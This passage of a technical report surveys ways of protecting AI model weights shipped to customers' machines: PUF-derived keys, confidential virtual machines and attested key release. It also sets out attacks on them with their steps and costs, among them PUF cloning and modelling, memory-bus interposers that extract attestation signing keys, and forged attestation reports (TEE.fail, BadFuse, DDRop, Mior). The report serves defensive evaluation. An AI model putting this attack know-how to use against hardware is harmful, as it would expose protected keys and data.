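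An attacker who can also rewrite the helper data can, in some designs, learn every bit of the response relative to the others, which leaves only two candidates for the whole response. For example, if the helper data lists which cells the chip should use, the attacker can change one entry to point to the neighbouring cell and restart the device. If the device fails no more often than before, the two cells hold the same value. The attacker then repeats this for other cells. A designer can block the attack by hashing the helper data into the key along with the response, so that any change to the helper data gives a wrong key.

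### PUFs made from ordinary parts

Millions of phones, cameras and cars in use have no PUF circuit. A software PUF uses device-specific behaviour in parts designed for other purposes, with no change to the hardware. Li and Merchant's 2026 survey compared 37 of these designs. The table gives the figures they collected for the main types, as the percentage of bits that differ.

| Part | How software exposes the variation | Between devices | Within one device | Time to read |
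|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Reading its power-up values | 43–51% | 0–10% | Milliseconds to seconds, at boot only |
| SRAM cache | Lowering the voltage until errors appear | 49% | Up to 6% | About 125 ms |
| Main memory (DRAM) | Reading it faster than it allows | 48% | Up to 6% | 3–90 ms |
| Flash | Writing a page repeatedly until bits flip | 42% | 13% | Minutes |
| Processor | Overclocking or undervolting | 31–51% | 1–11% | Microseconds |
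| GPU | Overclocking during matrix multiplication | 56% | 10% | Microseconds |

Some of these figures are averages and others are worst cases, and each team tested its own devices under its own conditions, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. The least reliable design in the survey uses a video-encoding circuit, where up to a third of the bits changed between readings. Two designs use the motion sensors in wearable devices, and one of them requires the wearer to shake and twist a hand to produce the response.

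Hamming distance can also make unrelated fingerprints look similar. Another type of DRAM PUF stops refreshing the memory and records which cells lose their contents over a minute or more. If 100 cells in a million decay on each of two devices, with none in the same position, the fingerprints differ in only 0.02% of positions. For this type, Li and Merchant prefer Jaccard similarity, the number of cells that decayed on both devices divided by the number that decayed on either.

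Power-up values of SRAM and DRAM can be read only at boot, because software soon overwrites them. Reading them again requires resetting the device. Li and Merchant count this as a limitation, and it is one if the model needs a fresh response while it runs. For a root key, it seems to me more of an advantage, because the chip needs the key only once, to unwrap the content key, and an app that starts later can't read the pattern.

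They name four obstacles to protecting models on edge devices this way. First, makers design digital hardware to hide its analogue behaviour, so software often needs modified firmware to reach it, and many edge chips have closed firmware. The right voltage or timing also has to be found for each platform. Second, few of the studies measured how much secrecy remained after error correction, which looks like a serious omission given the calculations above. Third, many designs are slow to read or interrupt normal work, for example with a system reset or overclocking. Fourth, few define the attacker. Someone who controls the operating system may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, record its answers, change the voltage or replace the helper data.

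No processor-based design has yet worked on an unmodified commercial processor. Of the types that need no special circuit, reading SRAM at boot looks most practical for a root key, and DRAM timing errors look most practical for anything that needs a key while the model runs.

### What changes and what stays the same

A chip that derives its key from a PUF does not store that key while switched off. It has no blown antifuses for an ion beam to reveal, and a thief who steals a device from a warehouse has to switch it on, or measure tiny differences between transistors, to learn anything about the key. Firmware can also erase the start-up pattern and the root key after unwrapping the content key.

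A PUF also ties the encrypted weights to one device. The chip derives a wrapping key that no other chip can derive, and the maker stores the content key encrypted under it, so a second machine with a copy of the whole disk can't decrypt the weights. In a neater version, the chip uses its PUF output as the seed for a private key and reveals only the matching public key, so the developer can encrypt the content key for that chip without anyone having seen its secret. The maker has to certify the public key at the factory, or a customer could submit one generated on a laptop and use its private key to decrypt the content key.

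The key still exists while the chip uses it. Most of the successful attacks on the RP2350 microcontroller reopened its debug port or made it run the attacker's code, and a PUF prevents neither. Code that runs early enough can read the SRAM cells the PUF uses, fetch the public helper data and compute the key. A chip can reserve some SRAM that only its key-generation hardware can read, which helps, but the security then comes from that access control rather than the PUF. The PUF also doesn't protect decrypted weights, which *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering in full from the shared memory of an NVIDIA Jetson board without any exploit.

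Some proposals use the PUF key to scramble the weights instead of encrypting them, which can give very little protection even with a good key. Rajendran and colleagues proposed such a scheme for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each layer has 512 columns of weights in 256 pairs, and each bit of the PUF key determines whether one pair is swapped. Without the key, accuracy fell from 96% to about 53%, and with three layers an attacker would have 2^768 combinations to try.

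In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) swapped one pair at a time and kept whichever order classified 5,000 labelled images better. In about seven minutes, this recovered 85% of the key bits and a model with 93% accuracy, compared with 59% for a network they trained from scratch on the same images. The attack worked without touching the PUF because every correct bit improves the model a little, so the attacker can find the bits separately. A partly correct AES key gives no such improvement, which is why the PUF key should wrap an ordinary content key.

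### Reading and copying a memory PUF

One argument for PUFs is that they make physical attacks harder. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes them as naturally more resistant to extraction because the response exists only during operation. Proponents also hope that opening the chip would disturb the transistors enough to destroy the key.

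SRAM PUFs have not held up well against laboratory attacks. Helfmeier and colleagues used an infrared laser to image the memory of a running microcontroller, and the whole PUF response can be read from the image. The chip was an old one, with features of 180 nanometres, and modern cells are much smaller. But the attack doesn't require an intact chip, because removing as much as 99% of its thickness doesn't change the response. Makers design SRAM PUFs to be stable across temperatures and voltages, and the same stability means that a chip with its back ground away still produces the right key. Coating PUFs, which measure a protective layer over the chip, do change when somebody cuts into that layer.

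Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) went further and made a physical copy. They read the start-up pattern of one chip, then used a focused ion beam to trim transistors on a second until its cells settled to the same values. The clone gave an identical response, and *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) reports that its memory still worked normally. The team attacked its own proof-of-concept PUF, so the result undermines the label "unclonable" but gives little evidence of what attacking a product would cost. Someone after a model's weights wouldn't need the clone, because once they have the pattern, an ordinary computer can combine it with the helper data to compute the key.

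A cheaper attack relies on SRAM losing its contents gradually when the power is cut. The attacker fills the SRAM with known values, cuts the power so briefly that only some cells lose them, and restarts the device. The chip then computes its key from a mixture of known values and true start-up values. By varying the length of the outage and comparing the device's outputs, the attacker works out the true values a few at a time. *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013) attributes the weakness to reusing the device's ordinary memory as a PUF. This reuse is what makes SRAM PUFs cheap, and every software version relies on it.

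### Learning to predict a strong PUF

A strong PUF faces a different problem, because its answers are there for the asking. The classic design, the arbiter PUF, sends two electrical signals racing through a chain of N stages. At each stage one challenge bit decides whether the signals run straight on or swap paths, and a circuit at the end reports which arrived first. Writing the challenge bits c as +1 or −1, the response is

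r = sign( Σ wᵢ·xᵢ ), with xᵢ = cᵢ · cᵢ₊₁ · … · c_N

where wᵢ stands for the small timing difference that stage i contributes. There may be 2^64 challenges, but 64 stages have only about 65 unknown numbers between them. Anyone who knows the design can turn each challenge into the x values and fit the w values by logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning.

In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) modeled simulated PUFs. For a PUF with 64 stages, they needed 2,555 challenge-response pairs and 0.13 seconds of computing to predict 99% of new responses. Most electrical strong PUFs produce a few million responses a second, so collecting the pairs takes milliseconds.

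Designers responded by XORing the outputs of several arbiter PUFs. Rührmair and colleagues needed 200,000 challenge-response pairs and 31 hours on one core of a desktop computer to model an XOR of six 64-stage PUFs. Designers can't add many more PUFs because the errors accumulate. If each of the six gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, their XOR is wrong about 23% of the time. Wisiol, Mursi and colleagues later reported in *Neural-Network-Based Modeling Attacks on XOR Arbiter PUFs Revisited* (2021) that neural networks needed orders of magnitude fewer pairs than earlier work had suggested.

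In *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) record what happened to later designs. The Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was broken in 2020, and a feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024. Such designs often had good uniqueness and passed standard randomness tests, but neither result is a good predictor of whether a machine can learn the design. A design that nobody has modelled may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has built yet. Fei and colleagues propose calculating how well any attacker could predict a response from the challenge-response pairs already seen, without training a model.

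The owner of a device that holds a shipped model can query its strong PUF for hours. If the developer's keys come from the PUF's responses, an owner with an accurate model of the PUF can compute those keys on another computer. Hashing the responses inside the chip before releasing them prevents this, unless the owner can probe the signals before they are hashed.

Modelling attacks don't apply to an SRAM PUF, which has only one response, so there are no others to predict. But some key generators use a strong PUF internally, reading it with a fixed list of challenges and never letting the responses leave the chip. Strieder, Frisch and Pehl (2020) found in *Machine Learning of Physical Unclonable Functions using Helper Data* that the public challenges and helper data can be enough to train a model of such a PUF.

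## Releasing the key only to a machine that proves its state

With fuses and PUFs, the means of getting the content key stays on the device permanently. If a remote server holds the key instead, it needs proof that the requesting machine is running developer-approved software and that the machine's owner can't read that software's memory. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) prevent the owner from reading the memory, and attestation provides the proof.

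### A virtual machine that its host can't read

A server usually runs several virtual machines under a control program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX remove this access, and a virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. The chip contains a small separate processor that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. When the hypervisor launches a confidential virtual machine, this secure processor generates a random AES key and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data to and from the memory chips. The controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes and decrypts whatever it reads back. The hypervisor never receives the key, so it gets only encrypted data if it copies the memory.

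Encryption doesn't stop a hypervisor from restoring an old copy of data or mapping two addresses to the same memory. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of each memory page's owner, and the hardware checks accesses against it. The hypervisor can still pause or stop the virtual machine at any time.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the weights must also reach the GPU safely. NVIDIA's Hopper generation was its first to offer a confidential mode, in which the GPU blocks the host from its memory and encrypts its traffic to and from the confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, up to eight Blackwell GPUs can work together over encrypted links. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

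The hypervisor chooses which GPU to attach and could attach one with protection switched off. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the virtual machine must therefore get a signed report from the GPU before relying on it. Intel recommends checking the processor and the GPU together, because the processor's protected environment sets up the secure channel between them.

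### What the chip signs

While the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's starting image, AMD's secure processor hashes it with SHA-384. The resulting 48-byte hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a single byte of the image. The secure processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware version, settings such as whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. It derives the signing key from fuses that AMD programmed at the factory, and AMD publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

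On Intel hardware, a machine proves its state in two steps. The processor first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, then checks the code and converts the report into a signed quote that anyone with Intel's certificates can verify. The hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave but can't change it undetected.

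A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. As Asad and colleagues point out, a chip will measure and sign for an image with a back door as readily as for any other. The developer of a shipped model usually builds the image, so it knows which measurement to expect. The customer worries instead that the developer's software might leak customer data, and can limit this risk by controlling the network connections.

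### The exchange, step by step

Before shipping, the developer encrypts the weights, builds the virtual machine image and writes a policy listing acceptable hardware, firmware and measurements. It gives the content key and the policy to a key broker, a server that releases a key only when a machine meets the policy. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and add a transport key, which Help Net Security describes as part of a recent standard for model weights.

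1. The customer starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures it.
2. The virtual machine asks the broker for the content key. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The virtual machine generates a transport key pair in its encrypted memory and computes h = SHA-384(nonce ‖ public key), where ‖ means joining the two strings.
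4. The processor signs a report with h in the free field. The GPU signs its own report, which also includes the nonce.
5. The virtual machine sends both reports and the public key to the broker.
6. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates and that nobody has revoked those certificates. It recomputes h and compares the rest of the reports with the policy.
7. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the content key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
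8. The virtual machine recovers the content key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

Without h in the signed report, an administrator could run the genuine image and forward its genuine reports with their own public key as the transport key. The broker would then encrypt the content key for the administrator. The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old report. An attacker could otherwise use one to get the content key if a flaw had since exposed the private key of the virtual machine that produced it.

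### What different attackers obtain

| Attacker | What they get | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | The nonce, the reports, the public key and the encrypted content key | The private transport key |
| Thief with the disk | The encrypted weights and the virtual machine image | The content key |
| Thief with the whole server, switched off | The same, plus a genuine chip | The broker's approval for the next start |
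| Administrator of the running server | Encrypted memory, the timing of the virtual machine's activity and the model's answers | The memory key and any way to change the image unnoticed |
| Customer with probes on the hardware | Whatever physical attacks can extract | Possibly nothing |

The stolen-disk row assumes that the virtual machine never saves the content key where the host can read it. The design in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires this. The stolen server is harmless only if the broker's policy can single it out or the developer learns of the theft in time.

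An administrator can also attack the software from outside, because the customer is allowed to send requests to the model. A request that exploits a bug in the inference server could make it return the contents of its memory, including the weights. The hardware would not detect this, because the approved program would be reading the memory. The image should therefore contain as little software as possible. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested image with a minimal set of packages and remote login disabled.

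The hypervisor can also attack the virtual machine through side channels. The two share caches and other circuits, and the hypervisor can interrupt the virtual machine at chosen moments and time what it does. On older AMD processors, a hypervisor could also watch how the encrypted memory changed and infer patterns in the data. Newer ones can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, and the virtual machine's owner can require this setting.

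### Physical attack is outside the vendors' promises

Asad and colleagues, who work at a confidential-computing company, write that a user of SEV-SNP must trust, among other things, AMD's manufacturing, its handling of root keys, the secure processor's firmware and the software inside the virtual machine. The user must also trust whoever houses the running machine not to probe the memory bus, disturb the voltage or open the chip. In a cloud, that is normally the same company that runs the hypervisor. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the company's administrators, but does have to trust the company not to attack its own hardware.

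This division is reasonable for a tenant in a large cloud, but it fits a shipped model much worse, because the customer who houses the machine is the person the developer wants to keep out.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* explicitly excludes physical attacks, side channels, a compromised key-release administrator and flaws in the inference code. NVIDIA presents the same design as a way for a model provider to keep exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises, but this holds only against customers who attack through software. Providers have to rely on contracts, inspections and locked racks to deal with the other threats.

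Researchers have extracted signing keys and read protected memory with equipment attached to the memory bus. Asad and colleagues take these results as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. They have a point for cloud tenants, but a developer deciding whether to ship weights should take the same results as a reason for caution. AMD has begun to defend against such attacks. Its current firmware checks at start-up for pairs of memory addresses that lead to the same cells, which one published attack used, and the attestation report shows whether the check was completed.

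### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a developer's weights. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer", whereas ordinary confidential AI protects the customer from the model. The developer signs the conditions, and the broker releases the key only to a launch that meets them. Like the exchange above, the standard requires a single-use challenge, a bound transport key and a revocation check, but it requires a GPU report only where the conditions call for one.

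OPAQUE published a preview specification, a Python toolkit and a suite of 91 tests. It reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This matters for attestation because an outsider can connect a measurement to published source code only if compiling that code always produces the same bytes.

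The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. It runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The 91 tests use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all of them shows that the protocol's logic works as written. A developer would still have to test the machine it planned to use, and would want outside cryptographers to study the standard, since it is so new.

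### Policies that travel with the file

CryptoTensors, the encrypted file format from Zhu and colleagues, can store the key's release conditions in the weight file. The header holds one policy for the program that loads the model and another for the broker, and the developer's signature covers both. To get the master key, the loader sends the header and the machine's measurements to the broker, which checks the signature and applies the broker policy.

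The customer's machine applies the first of the two policies, so a customer who edits the loader can skip it, unless the loader runs inside an attested virtual machine. The broker applies the second where the customer cannot tamper with it. The broker still needs its own rules, because a policy in a file the developer has already distributed keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a flaw in hardware the policy accepts.

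The format doesn't require a TEE. Zhu and colleagues designed it to need only a Python environment, so any administrator can access the key and the decrypted weights.

An encrypted model with 32 billion parameters took 95 seconds to load through the NumPy library, compared with 41 seconds for the ordinary format. Copying data took most of the time. In one 300-megabyte test, decryption took about 14% of the loading time. At the same speed, the terabyte model would load in about 24 minutes, including roughly three for decryption. Peak memory use tripled with the PyTorch library, though a better implementation could presumably avoid this.

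### NVIDIA's design and its first users

NVIDIA has published a complete reference design for running proprietary models on customers' premises. One implementation uses software from Fortanix, a key-management company, to check attestation reports and hold the keys. NVIDIA and Fortanix validated it on Dell servers with two AMD processors and eight Blackwell GPUs each. The eight GPUs in a server have about 760 gibibytes of memory in total, which is too little for a terabyte of weights but enough for the same model stored at one byte per parameter.

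A customer whose host machine runs Ubuntu 24.04 LTS has to build or install special packages, because the standard ones don't fully support AMD's and Intel's protections. Ubuntu 25.10 supports both.

Developers have started to ship valuable models this way. Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres* reports Dell's announcement that Google's Gemini models will run on Dell servers in customers' buildings. NVIDIA says Blackwell's confidential computing protects customers' prompts and the Gemini models in Google's on-premises offering. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, and another for Deepgram's speech models. Fortanix quotes an engineer at the voice-model company ElevenLabs, who says the technology lets hospitals, banks and governments run the company's models on their own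 servers.

All these accounts come from the companies selling the products. They are good evidence that developers will accept the risk, but they don't show that any customer has seriously tried to extract the weights.

界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. This newer option has a similar purpose and is meant for model developers that rent whole servers from other companies. The developer runs all the software on the server, including the part that normally belongs to the host. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the trust boundary includes the tenant's administrators but excludes the owner of the building. This suits a laboratory renting a cloud company's machines, but it would not protect the weights if the tenant were the customer the developer wanted to hide them from.

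### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured the slowdown from confidential mode by running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced output by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. At a 7.5% reduction, a customer would need about 8% more GPUs to do the same work.

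Encryption adds a fixed delay to each batch of work sent to the GPU, so many small batches slow the work more than a few large ones. These figures come from the manufacturer, for one model after tuning, and a less carefully tuned system may slow down more. Even twice the slowdown would be small compared with that of homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation.

### Which secrets remain

Attested key release fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, because the developer could publish the virtual machine image, the policy, the report format and the entire protocol without helping a thief. The long-lived secrets are the keys the broker holds and the signing key in each chip. The transport and memory keys must also stay secret, but they last only as long as the virtual machine.

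So the storage problem has moved from the content key to the signing key. Someone who extracts a signing key can forge a report for a machine that doesn't exist, put in their own transport key and receive the content key on a laptop. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key that made it is authorised or is one an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

What an attacker can do with one extracted key depends on which chips the broker accepts. If the broker accepts any genuine chip of a given model, the weights are only as safe as the weakest such chip in the world, and an attacker can buy one second-hand and spend as long as they like attacking it. Reports also identify the individual chip, so a broker can accept only the machines on a list, which makes a key from any other chip useless. The customer who owns a listed machine can still attack it, but the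 developer knows who the customer is. A policy that accepts several chip models is as weak as the weakest of them. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) makes the same point about data centres.

Releasing the key this way still leaves the developer better off than putting the content key in fuses. The developer can refuse a particular chip, see every request and change its policy after a flaw is discovered. AMD also derives each signing key partly from the firmware version, so a chip with updated firmware signs with a new key and the broker can reject the old one. Rejecting old keys doesn't help if someone has extracted the fused secret from which the chip derives all its signing keys, as researchers did with AMD's first SEV-SNP processors.

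Asad and colleagues describe the overall tradeoff as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. When a GPU is involved, there are usually two such parties, the processor maker and NVIDIA, and a serious failure at either could expose the weights.

### Sites without a connection

The machine normally needs the broker only at start-up, so a network failure prevents a restart but doesn't interrupt a model that is already running. A bank can probably manage this risk by paying for a second connection. A car that has to start in an underground garage can't rely on a connection, and if its maker stores the content key in the car instead, the system again depends on a root key in the chip.

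Some customers allow no outside connection. NVIDIA's design lets the developer load its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. A verifier there also needs NVIDIA's reference measurements and revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product, Trust Outpost, that keeps local copies of both. These copies go out of date, so a verifier on an isolated site will keep accepting a chip that NVIDIA has revoked until someone brings in an update.

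The local key service creates a harder problem because it keeps the content key permanently in the customer's building, on a different machine. NVIDIA assigns control of the key policy to the developer and control of the infrastructure to the customer, and its threat model doesn't cover a compromised key-release administrator. The key service therefore needs its own physical protection, such as a module that erases its keys when somebody opens it.

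### Taking back a released key

The Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw access when conditions change, but this does not take back a key that a server already holds. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. If a server is attested only when it starts in January and then runs until June, a revocation in February has no effect on it for four months.

A developer can limit how long a machine keeps the key by treating the key as a lease. The software in the virtual machine might repeat the attestation every hour and erase the content key and the weights if the broker refuses or doesn't answer. If the customer blocked the network, the model would stop at the end of the hour. An image with the check removed would have a different measurement and never receive the key. The virtual machine needs a clock that the host can't slow down, and the developer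 has to accept that a network failure of more than an hour will stop a paying customer's model.

The lease works only while the content key and the weights stay inside the virtual machine, because an extracted key will always decrypt the old file.

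## How proofs of a machine's state have been forged

Attested key release depends on a private key inside the processor. Since 2025, several research teams have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors or made a genuine processor sign a false report. Those who tampered with the hardware spent less than $1,000 on equipment.

### What a stolen signing key can do

A customer who breaks into one confidential virtual machine gets the content key and the weights of the model running there. The customer first needs access to the model and a server that the broker accepts, running the approved image. A thief with an extracted signing key needs none of these, and can sign a false report that the broker can't tell from a genuine one.

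A signing key is 32 bytes long on Intel's processors and 48 on AMD's, so a thief can easily copy or sell it. A stolen key works for any developer's model if the broker accepts that kind of chip and doesn't also check who is asking. The broker would log the release as an ordinary one.

Secret Network is a blockchain whose machines share one master secret and send it to each new machine that attests correctly. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the researchers behind an attack called WireTap joined the blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret. A broker that relied on attestation alone would likewise send a content key to a machine with a forged attestation.

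### Memory encryption that repeats itself

WireTap and its successor, TEE.fail, exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted bytes. The same data at a different address encrypts differently. Someone watching the traffic between processor and memory can't decrypt it, but can see when a value recurs at an address and match it with values they already know. An address that holds only 16 possible values produces only 16 different ciphertexts.

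This doesn't expose a random key that a program writes once, or the weights themselves. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, and those have far too many possible values to list. The leak comes from calculations that use a key. Intel's attestation signatures use ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. Anyone who learns k can compute the private key d from the signature (r, s) and the hash z of the signed message:

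d = (s·k − z) / r

where the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed public number. The signing code works through k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it reads one entry from a small table in protected memory. The encrypted entries repeat, so an observer can work out which entry the code read and therefore what the bits were. One signature was enough.

To see the traffic, an attacker needs a memory interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC showed that an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, could be built for under $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. Earlier work had put the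 cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and operators of confidential-computing services had often argued that these attacks needed expensive laboratories.

Intel's processors store their attestation keys in main memory, under the same encryption. Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key for each processor, and that key certifies the one that signs the machine's reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted a Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's service rated UpToDate, the best status available. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce valid reports without any trusted execution environment. The machine already had the latest firmware, so a broker that requires it is still exposed to this attack. According to the Ritual essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

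AMD's signing key stays inside the secure processor, so the interposer didn't reach it. But Chuang and colleagues did extract signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this doesn't stop someone from reading it on the memory bus. On a Secret Network machine, the team took the program's own key-exchange key instead of Intel's attestation keys. The transport key in an attested release serves a similar purpose and sits in similar memory, so protecting the chip maker's keys would not be enough.

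#### Borrowing a GPU's report

A broker that also demands a GPU report can still be deceived without NVIDIA's key, which nobody had extracted. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article from October 2025, NVIDIA's reports don't identify the virtual machine that the GPU is serving. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it with their forged Intel report. Two applications, a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. A developer in the broker's position would have had proof only that a genuine GPU existed somewhere. Closing this gap requires tying the GPU's report to the virtual machine, or at least to the processor beside it.

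#### WireTap and Battering RAM

Both attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail and targeted DDR4, the previous memory type. WireTap also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and it extracted the key that signs reports for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single program. It used a passive interposer and a logic analyser, with the memory slowed down so that the analyser could keep up (Keysight, 2025). The equipment cost less than $1,000, and according to the Ritual essay, the attack took under 45 minutes.

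Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer costing about $50 that alters memory traffic as it passes through. The researchers made two addresses lead to the same memory cells, which let them read and write SGX-protected memory. AMD's start-up check for such address pairs doesn't stop this, because the interposer can create them after the machine has started.

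When TEE.fail came out, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. That is mildly reassuring, but a forged report looks genuine and would leave little evidence.

### AMD's chain of keys and the seed behind it

Before SEV-SNP, each AMD server chip signed its reports with one fixed key. Anyone who could install old, flawed firmware could extract that key and claim to be running any version. The versioned keys of SEV-SNP are meant to prevent this. The chip's fuses hold a random root seed, and the boot code hashes it repeatedly:

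s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with version number v receives sᵥ and derives its signing key from it. (The real design runs such a chain for each of three layers of firmware and processor code.) Suppose version 10 has a flaw and an attacker extracts s₁₀. Hashing it repeatedly gives s₉, s₈ and every earlier value, so the attacker can pose as older firmware, which the broker can refuse. To pose as version 11, the attacker would have to reverse the hash to get s₁₁, which nobody knows how to do. The developer then only has to require version 11 or later.

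This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the root seed never leaves the boot code. Anyone who has s₂₅₅ can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Researchers extracted the seed in 2021 by disturbing a chip's supply voltage, which requires opening the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it using only software on Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP.

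The attack has two parts. One, called MilanLaunchy, runs unsigned code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw in how old firmware was decrypted. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and fixed it in new firmware, but the chip's permanent boot code still accepts the old firmware. The versioned keys were meant for this situation, since code running on old firmware should get only old keys.

The other part, BadFuse, defeats that protection. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them. Each bit of one-time-programmable memory can be set only once, but bits the factory left unset can still be set later. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this write access to get the seed. In one, they made the chip accept their own signing key, so it ran their firmware under a high version number. In the other, they altered the seed and recovered it bit by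 bit from the effects. Rewritable PUF helper data can also have this weakness. The attack needs only an ordinary Milan server and control of its firmware.

AMD got the details of BadFuse on 8 April 2026 and replied three weeks later that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". Its reason was that the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which itself uses an old, known flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* likewise calls that step a legacy attack that modern firmware prevents. This is true of a machine running modern firmware, but the reply overlooks that versioned keys exist because a remote broker can only infer a chip's firmware version from its signature. Once an attacker has the seed, a Milan chip running the 2021 firmware can sign as if it were fully updated.

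Shen and Qin suggest adding write protection to the fuses and enforcing their existing error checks, because a chip that detects altered bits can refuse to use them. AMD could also mix a hash of the firmware into each key, so that unauthorised firmware would get a useless one. AMD would then lose some flexibility, such as the ability to ship several releases under one version number. These changes mostly suit future chips. Requiring newer firmware doesn't solve the problem for Milan, so a developer should exclude the whole generation or accept only individual chips whose history it knows. Shen and Qin didn't demonstrate the attack on later generations.

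### Getting a genuine chip to sign a false report

An attacker who can change what the chip measures can forge a proof of the machine's state without the chip's signing key. Two attacks from the second half of 2026 work this way.

The DDRop attack, disclosed in September by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, uses a $159 interposer that runs at full DDR5 speed. The interposer makes the memory module ignore selected writes without alerting the processor. The old contents remain and still decrypt correctly, because server memory encryption doesn't check whether data is current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to take control of the tables that map memory on an Intel TDX machine. They then launched their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and Intel's trusted firmware put the false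 measurement into a valid report. They could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, with a 50% chance of success per attempt.

Installing the board takes minutes, and after that the attacker works entirely through software. The attack also affects AMD's processors, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the impact there more limited.

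Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, works without opening the machine. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and has a device such as a graphics card attached. At start-up, AMD's secure processor fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers redirected those writes to the graphics card, so start-up finished normally but part of the real table was never filled in. According to *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The researchers switched on debugging and read a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

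The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. AMD tells its users not to trust the BIOS, so Mior is among the attacks that SEV-SNP is meant to stop. AMD lists corrected secure-processor firmware dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the platform update in December. If the update raises the version number, the versioned keys should help, because a broker can then refuse machines that haven't installed it.

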